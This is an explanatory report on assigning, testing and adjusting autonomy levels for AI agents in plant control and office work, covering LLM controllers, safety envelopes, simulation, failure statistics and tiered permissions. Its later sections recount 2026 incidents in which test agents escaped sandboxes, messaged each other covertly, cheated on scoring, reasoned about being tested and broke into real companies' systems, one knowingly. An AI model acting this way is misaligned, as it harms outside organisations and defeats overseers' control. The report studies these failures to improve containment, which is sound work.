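Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, used a language model as the controller to keep two small laboratory heaters at a target average temperature. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 took an average of 34 seconds, and up to 73, to settle on a command. The heaters stayed on in the meantime, so the model's readings went out of date and the software often had to query it again. The model's average error was about 35 per cent larger than that of a PID controller, the standard industrial feedback controller. In a simulation that paused while the model answered, its error was nearly three times the PID controller's.

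The models also made mistakes in physics. One model gave both heaters equal power without considering that one was already hotter, and the hotter heater overheated. Vyas and Mercangöz also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they would not necessarily answer faster.

Vyas and Mercangöz propose a framework much like Simplex. It tries each command in a simulation first and passes control to a cautious fallback or a person if the model cannot find a valid command within a set number of attempts. Even so, they suggest language models in industry might start as advisers on non-critical matters.

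Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, had GPT-4o run the heater and fan in a real greenhouse about half a metre wide, with a live plant inside. The model followed the target temperature reasonably well without any special training. The researchers could also change its priorities in ordinary language, for example by asking it to use the fan less, whereas an engineer would normally have to retune a conventional controller. This is an advantage where the goals change often.

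A simple envelope, such as a limit on heater power, would not have stopped one failure. Rasheed and colleagues asked the model to warm the greenhouse from 28.4°C to 31°C, using records of an earlier experiment as a guide. The software failed to retrieve the records, but the model still cited "historical data" to justify setting the heater to 75 per cent and turning on the fan, which brings in cooler air. Both settings were within the permitted range, though anyone who read the log would quickly have spotted the problem.

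In the longest test in a real building, a language model chose an office's heating and cooling settings for about seven and a half weeks. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, a review of 66 studies, report that it cut energy use by 47.9 per cent. *ThermoLLM* (2026) adds that dissatisfaction with comfort fell by 26.3 per cent, and concludes that this kind of control is "already highly feasible".

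Neubauer and colleagues are much more cautious. They judged none of the 66 studies ready for industry to adopt, and 12 of the 15 studies on control used only simulations. They also found that the control prototypes had no formal layer of constraints between the model and the equipment. These views are compatible, because results from one office can show that the method is feasible but not that it is reliable. A wrong setting in an office also usually causes discomfort rather than injury.

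Newer models have done well in simulation. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026), several agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna watered and fertilised a simulated wheat crop for 241 days. They performed about as well as a reinforcement-learning controller in the conditions it had trained on, and much better when the weather, soil and location changed. They also used far less water and fertiliser. Language models suit this task because a crop needs only a few decisions a day, so slow answers do no harm.

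A fixed program checked that each action was valid before the simulator carried it out. Another agent reviewed the proposed amounts, but it could only approve, raise or lower them, not cancel an unnecessary treatment. That restriction is strange because fertiliser can't be removed from the soil once it has been applied.

Other researchers are testing smaller models, which could run on a plant's own computers. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) has so far tested them only on single-zone heating benchmarks. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the language model does not control individual machines directly. It sits above a production line's existing automation, reads text reports of events and coordinates the work.

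### Narrow controllers and general agents

The success of the Google and Yokogawa systems is only limited evidence that a language-model agent could do the same work safely, because language-model agents differ from those systems in ways that affect how well engineers can test and contain them.

| | Narrow learned controller | General language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | A fixed list of measurements, such as the 50 that Luo and colleagues used | Almost any text, including manuals, work orders and messages |
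| **Outputs** | A fixed list of settings | Text, which may call any tool the agent has |
| **Speed** | Depends on the model; Luo and colleagues needed an answer within a minute | Often seconds or minutes; 34 seconds on average on Vyas and Mercangöz's heaters |
| **Testing** | Engineers can vary each input and compare the response with known physics | Far too many possible inputs to cover, and answers may vary between runs |
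| **Instructions in text** | No effect, though false sensor readings can mislead it | A hidden instruction can change what it does |

Narrow controllers are easier to test, but they still need careful testing. Luo and colleagues found that their model's predictions of energy use often didn't depend on the settings. The model still scored well because the settings had hardly changed in its training data. The researchers found the fault by changing one setting at a time, such as the chilled water temperature, and checking whether the prediction changed as an expert would expect.

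Operators can also make a language model behave more like a narrow controller. If the checker accepts only a number for the flow of cooling water, the agent's output is as restricted as any other controller's. Its inputs could still be a problem, so operators should send it only measurements, not maintenance reports. With both restrictions in place, however, the agent loses most of its advantages over a small numerical model.

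### What approval costs

A system that chooses new settings every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. An operator who took three minutes to check each one would spend more than 14 hours a day on checks. If a person had to approve every decision, the plant would in practice have to change its settings less often or accept careless approvals.

The energy savings can be large. A site that uses 10 million kilowatt-hours a year for cooling, at £0.20 each, would save £200,000 a year by using 10 per cent less. Faster responses can also improve quality, as on JSR's column, where the weather could suddenly change the process.

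Staff shortages strengthen the case for autonomous control. JSR's head of production technology said that the people who keep its plants safe were ageing and that there were too few to replace them. Vyas and Mercangöz cite an estimate that 2.1 million American manufacturing jobs could go unfilled by 2030. They also argue that operators have little experience of rare faults and, under stress, often rely on memory instead of official procedures. A controller that works steadily through the night could prevent some of these mistakes. Yokogawa and its customers say theirs does, but their announcements don't include error counts from before and after the controller was introduced.

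It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from removing approval. Google had already reported large savings from its advisory system, and the later trials compared AI with conventional or manual control, not the same controller with and without a person approving its choices. Requiring an operator's approval would probably lose little of the gain at a plant whose best settings change once a day, but could lose most of it if they change every few minutes.

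### What the envelope cannot stop

A checker can guarantee that each command is within its limits, but guaranteeing what the plant will do afterwards is much harder. Luo and colleagues therefore used 59 absolute limits on settings and another 24 limits on later measurements, such as temperatures, which depended on the model's predictions. They found it impossible to guarantee that the plant would always meet these 24, and both the learned and the conventional controller sometimes broke them.

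Writing the limits was also difficult. The building managers could easily recognise a bad situation but could not list every such situation beforehand. Some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted action.

A series of permitted commands can therefore do harm. Suppose the cooling agent switches the flow between 50 and 52 every ten minutes. The reactor's temperature hardly changes, so the checker accepts every command, but the valve moves more than 52,000 times a year and may wear out early. The plant could prevent this by limiting the number of changes per day, but only if someone anticipated the problem.

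Separate controllers can together cause a problem that none of them would cause alone, as trading programs did in the flash crash. Suppose ten reactors share pumps that can supply 500 cubic metres of water an hour, and each reactor has an agent that may request up to 60. On a hot afternoon, the agents could request 600 in total. Each request would be within its own envelope, yet some reactors would get less water than their checkers had assumed. A limit on the combined flow would help, but the plant would also need a rule for which reactor gets water first.

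Slow effects are harder still to catch, because a checker that predicts only ten minutes ahead will miss damage that takes weeks to develop. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues worked on, the order in which the chillers started affected how evenly they ran over several weeks, so the team did not let the learned controller choose it.

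## Why are the highest autonomy levels tried in simulation, and what can simulation not show?

A simulation can run through weeks of a plant's operation in an afternoon, which may reveal slow damage that a checker misses. Engineers can also give a system full autonomy in simulation, which nobody would risk on a working plant. The results are useful only if the simulated plant behaves like the real one. The test is also safe only if the system's actions stay inside the simulation. In 2026, AI agents being tested at two leading companies got into other organisations' live systems.

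### Sandboxes, simulations and test rigs

A sandbox limits what an agent's actions can reach, while a simulation imitates how the agent's surroundings would respond to them. A copy of the firm's accounts software with no connection to the bank is a sandbox for the payments agent, even though it doesn't imitate a supplier who complains. A simulated reactor on an engineer's laptop imitates the plant, but it is not a sandbox if the laptop is connected to the office network.

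A digital twin is a simulation that engineers keep matched to one plant using that plant's measurements. As scale builds up in the real cooling jacket, the simulated jacket should also get worse at removing heat. **Hardware-in-the-loop** testing connects real control equipment to a simulated process. In the cooling example, the programmable logic controller would receive artificial temperatures and send its commands to a simulated valve. In **shadow running**, the AI system receives live readings from a working plant. The plant records the system's choices but doesn't carry them out.

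| | Real parts | Imitated parts | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation** | The AI system | The plant and its controllers | The agent cuts the cooling at the most vigorous stage of the reaction |
| **Digital twin** | The AI system and the plant's recent measurements | The plant's response | A setpoint suits a clean jacket but not this one |
| **Hardware in the loop** | The AI system and the controller | The physical process | A command arrives late or in a format that the controller rejects |
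| **Shadow running** | The AI system, the plant and its readings | None, but the system's choices have no effect | The agent misreads a faulty sensor |

A digital twin can also stay in use after a system goes live, to test each command before the real system carries it out, as in the framework from Vyas and Mercangöz. They call this assessment "risk-free", but carrying out the command afterwards still involves risk, because a bad command may pass the trial if the twin is inaccurate.

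### From the simulator to the plant

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that operators start these tests on purpose-built infrastructure, where a crude imitation of the plant is acceptable because it makes each round quicker. As the AI system matures, operators should move to more realistic equipment that is still separate from production, including hardware in the loop. The system should enter production only after sufficient testing, though the agencies do not say how much is sufficient. They describe its first period in production as additional testing.

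The agencies add that software copies of controllers can speed up testing when physical effects do not need modelling. These copies would suit a test of whether the cooling agent's messages reach the controller, but not of whether the reactor overheats.

JSR and Yokogawa followed a similar order with their distillation column, including a form of shadow running in which operators judged the controller's instructions.

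Shadow running uses real data, but it cannot show what happens when several of the system's choices take effect in a row. Suppose operators hold the cooling flow at 54 cubic metres an hour while the agent proposes 52. Ten minutes later, the agent receives readings from a reactor cooled at 54 and proposes 52 again. If it had controlled the flow, it might have gone to 52, then 50, then 48, until the reactor was too hot. Engineers would see the repeated disagreement with the operators but not the overheating, so they still need a simulation to test how the agent's successive choices would affect the reactor.

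### Do the frameworks confine full autonomy to simulation?

The frameworks generally call for testing before deployment but do not restrict the top level to simulation. Feng and colleagues come closest to such a restriction. They make two exceptions for L5 agents, one of which is for closed environments such as simulations. The other is for tasks in which a person's involvement makes the result worse, and they do not limit it to simulation.

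Zheng and colleagues require much stronger justification and safeguards at A4 and A5, but they do not require simulation. Their procedure lowers the permitted level when the risk is too high, and requires the company to redesign the application if the risk is unacceptable even at A1. Their examples of the most capable systems include unmanned factories and self-running supply chains, which are not confined to a simulator.

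IMDA does not tie its sandbox-only option to any degree of human involvement. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) is stricter and opposes even developing such agents.

Trying the highest levels in simulation is therefore sensible but not an established rule, and Yokogawa's controllers eventually ran outside the simulator. Good results in simulation do not automatically justify the same autonomy elsewhere. Feng and colleagues would certify an agent's level only for a specific environment, so an agent certified in a simulator would need a new certificate for the plant.

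### What a simulator makes possible

Overheating a simulated reactor wastes only a little computing time. Real equipment also takes a long time to set up, and *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives this setup time as a reason for having language-model agents experiment on a simulator instead. The agents repeatedly observe the simulator's state, form hypotheses and adjust its settings. The work is a proof of concept for automated experiments and does not test whether the agents could run a plant.

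Simulation also lets engineers test an agent on rare failures that no grid operator would deliberately cause on a live network. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in electricity networks, such as overloaded lines or voltages more than 5 per cent from their normal value. The researchers tested it on 39 failure scenarios in three standard model networks, with 14, 30 and 57 connection points. The agent could disconnect a line, calculate the effect and try another repair if problems remained.

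Simulated runs are easy to repeat, which matters because a language model may respond differently to the same situation. IMDA recommends running each test several times, with small variations, and testing at a large enough scale to find rare harmful behaviour. Engineers could start the cooling agent 1,000 times from the same reactor temperature and change only one sentence in its instructions.

A simulation also lets engineers remove supervision. If the cooling agent makes a bad choice on a live reactor, an operator should step in at once, so nobody learns whether the agent would have corrected itself. In a simulator, engineers can leave it alone until it recovers or the simulated reactor shuts down. The evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose begins without a user for the same reason. AI companies sometimes go further and switch off a model's usual safeguards to measure what the model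 itself can do.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising, so statisticians take the highest plausible failure rate to be the value of *p* at which it is exactly 5 per cent:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

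The 3 in the 3/*n* rule of thumb appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The value 3/*n* is called a 95 per cent upper bound.

After 300 runs without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the agent fails less than 1 per cent of the time. One failure in the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent. To bring it back to 1 per cent, they would need about 470 runs in total, with no further failures. If they change the agent to correct the fault, the count strictly starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

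The 39 grid scenarios are far too few for this purpose. Even if a system passed them all, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 7 per cent, and that limit would apply only to failures like those the researchers chose.

Dangerous equipment has to meet much lower failure rates. A common target for a safety function that runs continuously is safety integrity level 3, which requires less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Showing this takes about 30 million hours without such a failure, or about 3,400 years at one plant.

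A simulator that ran 1,000 times faster than the plant could cover those hours in about 12 days on 100 computers. That is feasible for a small numerical controller, but a language-model agent that chose a setpoint every ten minutes would make 180 million decisions. At three seconds and a penny per decision, this would take one copy of the agent 17 years, or 100 copies about two months, and cost £1.8 million.

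Engineers can save time by simulating only the dangerous moments. Suppose a cooling pump fails once every ten years, and the agent handles all 3,000 simulations that begin with a failed pump. The upper bound is then an accident in 0.1 per cent of pump failures, or at most about one accident from this cause every 10,000 years. The engineers need real maintenance records to know how often the pump fails, and they have to repeat the calculation for every other cause they can think of.

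The runs must also differ in conditions that could affect the outcome. Three thousand runs that all begin with the reactor at 80°C provide very little evidence about a pump failure at 88°C.

### The gap between simulation and reality

These numbers describe the real plant only if the simulator represents it correctly. Suppose the simulator leaves out conditions that occur in a fraction *q* of the plant's operating hours. The system might fail every time it meets them, so a cautious engineer would use:

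**highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n + q**

After 30 million simulated hours without a failure, the upper bound on the hourly failure rate in simulation, 3/*n*, is one in ten million. But if the conditions missing from the simulator occur in one real hour out of 10,000, the system could still fail about once every 14 months. Reducing that share, *q*, takes a better simulator or experience with the real plant, not more simulated hours.

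In Vyas and Mercangöz's heater tests, the language model's error was nearly three times a conventional controller's in simulation, but only about 35 per cent larger on the real heaters. The researchers did not design the tests to measure this gap, so the results do not establish its cause. The simulation left out the wait for each of the model's answers but still made the model look worse, so engineers cannot assume that simulation always overstates performance.

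An agent's behaviour can also depend on the software around it. After agents escaped from its tests, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer infrastructure during cyber security tasks. It reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its product is safer than its test set-up, but a difference that large means a test result applies to the whole configuration, not just the model. If a plant tested its cooling agent with strict instructions and then relaxed them, the live agent could behave worse than the tested one.

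Some faults are missing from a simulation because nobody thought to include them. For example, a technician might leave a manual valve half closed after maintenance, making the real flow lower than the controller's setting. A simulator with perfect thermometers would also not show the effects of the sensor drift that Luo and colleagues found.

People are even harder to simulate. A test set of invoices contains the frauds that staff already know about, while a real fraudster keeps changing an invoice until a version gets through. Operators also adapt to an agent, perhaps by checking it less closely after a good month. IMDA warns that some failures between cooperating agents may appear only over time and under realistic conditions.

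More realistic tests can find some of these problems. IMDA describes how Google and Singaporean government agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen on several public-sector tasks. In one task, the agent questioned real chatbots, some of them in a staging environment, and had to deal with slow pages and usage limits. It often failed to copy long answers accurately because it worked from screenshots. A simulated chatbot that passed its answers to the agent as text would have hidden this fault.

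### Agents that recognise a test

A simulation can match the plant perfectly and still mislead if the agent behaves differently in the simulation than in the plant. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and ran the full emissions controls only during those tests. Programmers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

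ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, or when they appear to mistake ordinary work for one. They link this to developers optimising agents for performance on key tests. They give no measurements, but records from 2026 show models reasoning about their tests and acting on the conclusions.

In OpenAI's tests, some agents read a public description of how an evaluation was scored. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they concluded that it might not count unless they had also found it in the intended way. As a result, many kept attacking other companies' systems for days. OpenAI's own scoring program did not check how agents found the answer, so the extra work could not have improved their scores.

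Anthropic found that models can also mistake real systems for part of a test. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its planned action would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. The year was correct, but it may have looked invented because a model's training data ends some time before people use it.

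An agent that recognises a plant simulator may be more careful with it than with the real reactor, and one that mistakes the real reactor for a simulator may try something it would otherwise avoid. A small numerical controller is much less likely to do either, because it receives only measurements, not text about its situation.

Clean runs are also weaker statistical evidence when the agent recognises the simulator. If the cooling agent had worked out that it was in a simulator in 270 of its 300 clean runs, only the other 30 would show how it behaves when it believes the reactor is real. The upper bound on its failure rate would then be about 10 per cent, not 1 per cent. Engineers would struggle to count the runs in which the agent recognised the simulator, because it may not write down what it has noticed.

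Making a simulation more realistic should make a model less likely to recognize that it is in one, but it also makes the model less likely to notice when it reaches something real. Anthropic points out that cyber security tests commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence to a model that it has left the test.

### The tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, without all the safeguards it uses in its public products. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and many were not supposed to communicate with one another. OpenAI assumed that blocking direct connections was enough, but all the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was itself connected to the internet. They used it to get online and to leave messages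 for each other.

The agents ran their own commands on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, the platform for AI researchers, and obtained some private data and login credentials. They also gained administrator access to a computing cluster that OpenAI used for research, and entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also accessed an account at another, unnamed service. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

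OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. One of its teams noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests, but the people leading the response did not realise agents had been using it to communicate. Within days, the agents were online and exchanging messages again.

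Most public information about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch a new kind of failure.

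The design of the test also contributed. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent needs an acceptable way to stop when a task is impossible. In a simulated plant, for example, if no flow of cooling water can save the batch, the agent should hand over to the operators. Scoring that handover as a failure encourages the agent to try something worse.

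OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cyber security tests. It found six, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organisations. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, had supplied the environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models did not have to get around a barrier.

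In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It extracted login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real computers, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In the last, an unreleased research model broke into a company's web application after scanning about 9,000 possible targets. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

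The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 identified the targets as real in all four runs and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned its way to rejecting it, while the research model stopped once it concluded that the targets were real. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish that they do.

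Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That view fits the runs in which the models believed they were attacking a simulation, since the same actions in a closed environment would have given Anthropic the same information and harmed nobody. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because the model knew its target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If such runs occurred at random, a trial of 300 runs would have had a 1.3 per cent chance of including one. But four of the six came from a single scenario, so repeating the right scenario would have been a much better way to find the problem than running more tests overall.

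### Keeping the test contained

Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have made the incidents less likely. It also thinks Claude would probably have stayed offline if its instructions had clearly listed the systems in scope, though clearer instructions are no substitute for a network block.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in more of its tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This protects only against harm that takes longer than 30 minutes, and agents can do a great deal in that time. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically.

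Full isolation makes some tests less informative, because an agent that will use live websites may behave differently with a few imitation pages. IMDA advises organisations to weigh realism against the risk of giving an agent access to real systems too early, and Anthropic wants a wider discussion of whether internet access is worth the risk in tests of powerful models. A plant's cooling agent rarely needs an outside connection in its first tests, because a simulated reactor can supply everything the agent reads and changes.

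Later tests are harder to isolate. A digital twin needs measurements from the live plant, and the agent may be able to send commands back through that connection unless it is one-way. A controller on a test rig may still have the settings it used in the plant, including the addresses of live equipment. An agent can also find credentials for live systems. The coding agent at PocketOS was working in a staging environment when it found a key that could delete the live database. Before each test, an engineer can use the agent's own machine and credentials to try to reach the live controller and the internet, and start the agent only if both attempts fail.

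## How is a level assigned, raised and lowered?

Once an agent has passed its tests, an organisation has to decide what the agent may do on live systems, and revisit that decision as the agent, its work and its supervisors change. The autonomy scales describe the options but mostly give no method for choosing between them. Most procedures for choosing start from how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

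### Scoring the risk

IMDA lists factors that affect how much harm an agent could do and how likely that harm is. The amount of harm depends on how much error the work can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can write as well as read, and whether people can reverse its changes. The likelihood depends on how autonomous the agent is, how complex the task and the surrounding system are, whether the agent is exposed to outside systems, and whether another company supplies or runs it. Outside systems are in both lists because an agent that uses the web can leak data to it and can also pick up a hidden instruction from it.

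Because autonomy is itself one of the risk factors, a firm has to propose a level before it can estimate the risk. If the risk at that level is too high, the firm tries a lower one. Zheng and colleagues follow this procedure at ExxonMobil.

IMDA gives no weights or cut-offs. Two firms could therefore follow its framework carefully and still reach different levels for the same agent.

### The Dayos tiers

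Dayos, a Singapore company that sells office automation software, scored each type of IT help-desk ticket when it replaced its help-desk system with an AI agent. According to IMDA's case study, the company considered how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
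| **1** | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Resolves the ticket once the user confirms. A reviewer later audits a sample. |
| **2** | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix. An engineer must approve it. |
| **3** | 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

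Dayos, which sells the platform that the agent runs on, reports these figures itself, along with a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study gives no error rates, so it shows how one company divided its work but not whether the division was safe.

Asking whether review is realistic is a good idea, because a firm might otherwise require approval for actions that nobody has time to check. However, Tier 1 is less safe than it looks. An impostor who asks for a password reset is also the user who confirms it. Dayos considers every Tier 1 action reversible, but changing the password again the next day doesn't undo the impostor's reading of the files.

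The boundary between the tiers also needs a clearer definition. Access requests are in tier 1 and permission changes are in tier 3, but granting someone access usually changes their permissions.

### A level for each kind of action

Dayos assigned levels to types of ticket rather than to the agent as a whole. A single level works badly for an agent that does both safe and dangerous things. If the firm bases the level on the most dangerous action, people will spend their time approving harmless ones, but basing it on the most common action may let the agent do something dangerous without approval.

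Several recent proposals set autonomy separately for different parts of an agent's work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening authority for one class of action at a time, with separate records of approvals, changes and outcomes for each class. A good record in one class does not count towards another. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) similarly sets autonomy for each skill.

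For the payments agent, the levels might be:

| Action | Possible harm | Can staff undo it? | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read an invoice** | A wrong total, or a hidden instruction that affects later steps | Yes, they can read it again | Acts alone |
| **Draft a payment** | A wrong amount or account in the draft | Yes, until somebody releases it | Acts alone, but a finance officer releases the payment |
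| **Pay a known supplier up to £500** | A wrong or duplicate payment | Usually, if the supplier cooperates | Acts alone, within a daily cap |
| **Add a new payee** | Payments to a fraudster | They can remove the account, but may not recover money already sent | Barred; a staff member does it after calling the supplier |

The firm also has to consider what the permissions allow in combination. An agent that can pay known suppliers could pay anyone if it could also add payees, even though adding a payee moves no money and staff can reverse it in seconds. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues require a separate assessment of each deployed combination of capabilities.

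MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, still sorts whole agents into five levels, but uses the levels to decide how much scrutiny each agent gets. Agents at the bottom get a quick review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the top get a review of their technical design and, where appropriate, testing.

### Earning a higher level

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes three stages of promotion. The first is shadow running, and the second is a trial in which a person reviews every result. The third is production, where the organisation's policy determines which results a person reviews.

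The clerk would first decide every small payment without seeing the agent's answer. The agent would then prepare the payments and the clerk would check each one. Finally, the agent would pay small invoices on its own, and the clerk would check a sample.

CHAP recommends measuring how often the agent agrees with people, how often they override it, how often it declines to answer, and whether its performance holds up across teams and kinds of data. It leaves the thresholds to each organisation. Agreement is imperfect evidence because an agent can agree with people by making the same mistakes they do.

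Suppose the firm pays 50 small invoices a day and wants 95 per cent confidence that the agent gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. The 3/*n* rule of thumb then requires about 3,000 payments without an error, which takes 60 working days. If the firm adds five payees a month, meeting the same standard for new payees would take 50 years. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls for this kind of calculation, a power analysis, before any promotion. It accepts that some actions may never qualify for more autonomy on their own record, even if every result so far has been good.

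The record is also only as reliable as the checking behind it. If reviewers approve more proposals unchanged while staff reverse more of the results, the reviewers are probably missing errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats that pattern as a reason not to promote the agent. It also warns against recording only the actions an agent carried out, since leaving out abandoned proposals makes the agent look better than it is.

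A person should make the final decision. *The Digital Apprentice* requires both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation before an agent is promoted. At the firm, the finance director would be better placed to give that authorisation than the head of the team that built the agent, because the team head wants the agent to succeed.

An organisation can also expand an agent's use without changing its level. Singapore's GovTech, which builds digital services for the government, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for use on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It used this phase to build central logging and fix early problems. Developers in other agencies get the agents next, then contractors. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) likewise recommends starting with lower-risk uses and increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance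 grow.

Safin and Balta describe how an agent at a public body gained more autonomy. The agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the right department. At first, an expert had to approve every email. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers removed that step and sent only low-confidence cases to an expert. They considered the emails reversible because the recipients could spot a document that had reached the wrong department. IMDA, by contrast, lists sending communications as irreversible. Both views are reasonable, because a colleague can return a misdirected document, but disclosure to an outsider can't be undone.

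### ExxonMobil's data-repair agents

ExxonMobil's system for repairing gaps in drilling data is capable of C4 but runs at A3 because a bad repair could corrupt other data. At that level, a supervisor monitors the results, approves consequential repairs and can intervene.

Zheng and colleagues also explain why the company allows the system to act. Staff can check the repairs against the original data and reverse them, and each agent reasons through only three or four steps. Software limits how many times an agent can repeat a step, keeps a log that can't be altered, and passes the user's identity to each tool so that the log shows who the agent was acting for.

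Repairs are less reversible than claimed. Zheng and colleagues warn that a bad repair can silently lower the quality of the data. Staff cannot reverse an error until they notice it, and by then people may have made decisions based on the data.

The company could also run the same system at A2, where the system would recommend repairs and people would carry them out. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an organisation could start at A2, move up to A3 as its tools for undoing mistakes improve, and return to A2 if conditions change. They give no error rate that would justify either move. They rule out A4, however capable the system is, because the company is not prepared to delegate that much on a platform it depends on.

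### Losing a level

In *The Digital Apprentice*, demotion is automatic when quality falls. Making demotion easier than promotion suits payments. If the firm demotes the agent needlessly, a clerk has to check 50 invoices a day, which takes two and a half hours at three minutes each. If it demotes the agent too late, it may lose money it cannot recover.

**Changes to the agent** are the clearest trigger, because a new model, tool or set of credentials can make the old record irrelevant. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void an agent's profile, changes that require some retesting, and changes that have no effect. They also give each profile an expiry date, in case something changes without anyone noticing. IMDA suggests a light review for small changes to the agent's instructions and a full one for a new model. But a small change in wording can have a large effect. If someone replaces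 "pay after delivery" with "pay promptly", the agent may start paying for goods that never arrive.

An agent can also lose autonomy when its **performance worsens**. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes an agent for repairing computer networks that loses autonomy for any type of fault it fails to fix too often. If failures rise across all types, the whole system can return to giving advice. Frequent human overrides trigger a review, which could lead to demotion. A review is sensible because overrides can rise when the agent gets worse or when reviewers become more careful.

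**Changes in the surroundings** can call for a lower level even if the agent stays the same. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that performed well in tests under normal market conditions. If the market becomes much more volatile, those results are still accurate but no longer apply, and the agent might have to trade smaller amounts, ask for approval or only make recommendations. Shajari tested the software behind this idea with a simulated broker, so its performance in a real market is unknown.

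A change in staffing can also be a reason to lower a level. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) includes reviewers' workload and response deadlines in its rules for whether an action may go ahead. If the bank holds payments overnight for a clerk to check, the agent should lose permission to send them while the clerk is on holiday without cover.

Lowering a system's level also requires a fallback, such as the plant's conventional controller or a clerk who still has the time and skill to process invoices by hand.

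### Permissions that follow a score

Some designs automate both promotion and demotion. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services, describes one that scores an agent from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25 per cent of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20 per cent each, and efficiency for 15 per cent.

Every agent starts with permission only to read. As its score rises, it can write, with human approval for high-risk actions, and then modify things more freely. At 91 points or above, it has full access, and people review its actions only afterwards. To enter a tier, an agent's score must stay five points above the tier's lower limit for 50 actions, but the agent drops out as soon as its score falls below the limit. The gap keeps an agent near the boundary from constantly moving between tiers.

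Fifty actions are far too few to justify full access. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one of every 100 actions has about a 60 per cent chance of completing 50 without one. The weighted score can also hide a safety problem. An agent with a safety score of 85 and perfect scores on everything else would get 97, which is enough for full access. AWS adds a separate minimum for safety to prevent this, but does not say how high the minimum should be.

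Human judgement also affects the score. If operators reject 30 per cent of an agent's proposals, its safety score cannot exceed 70. An operator who approves everything without looking therefore helps the agent earn a promotion. AWS also inserts test cases with known correct behaviour into live work, which gives some evidence that does not depend on the operator.

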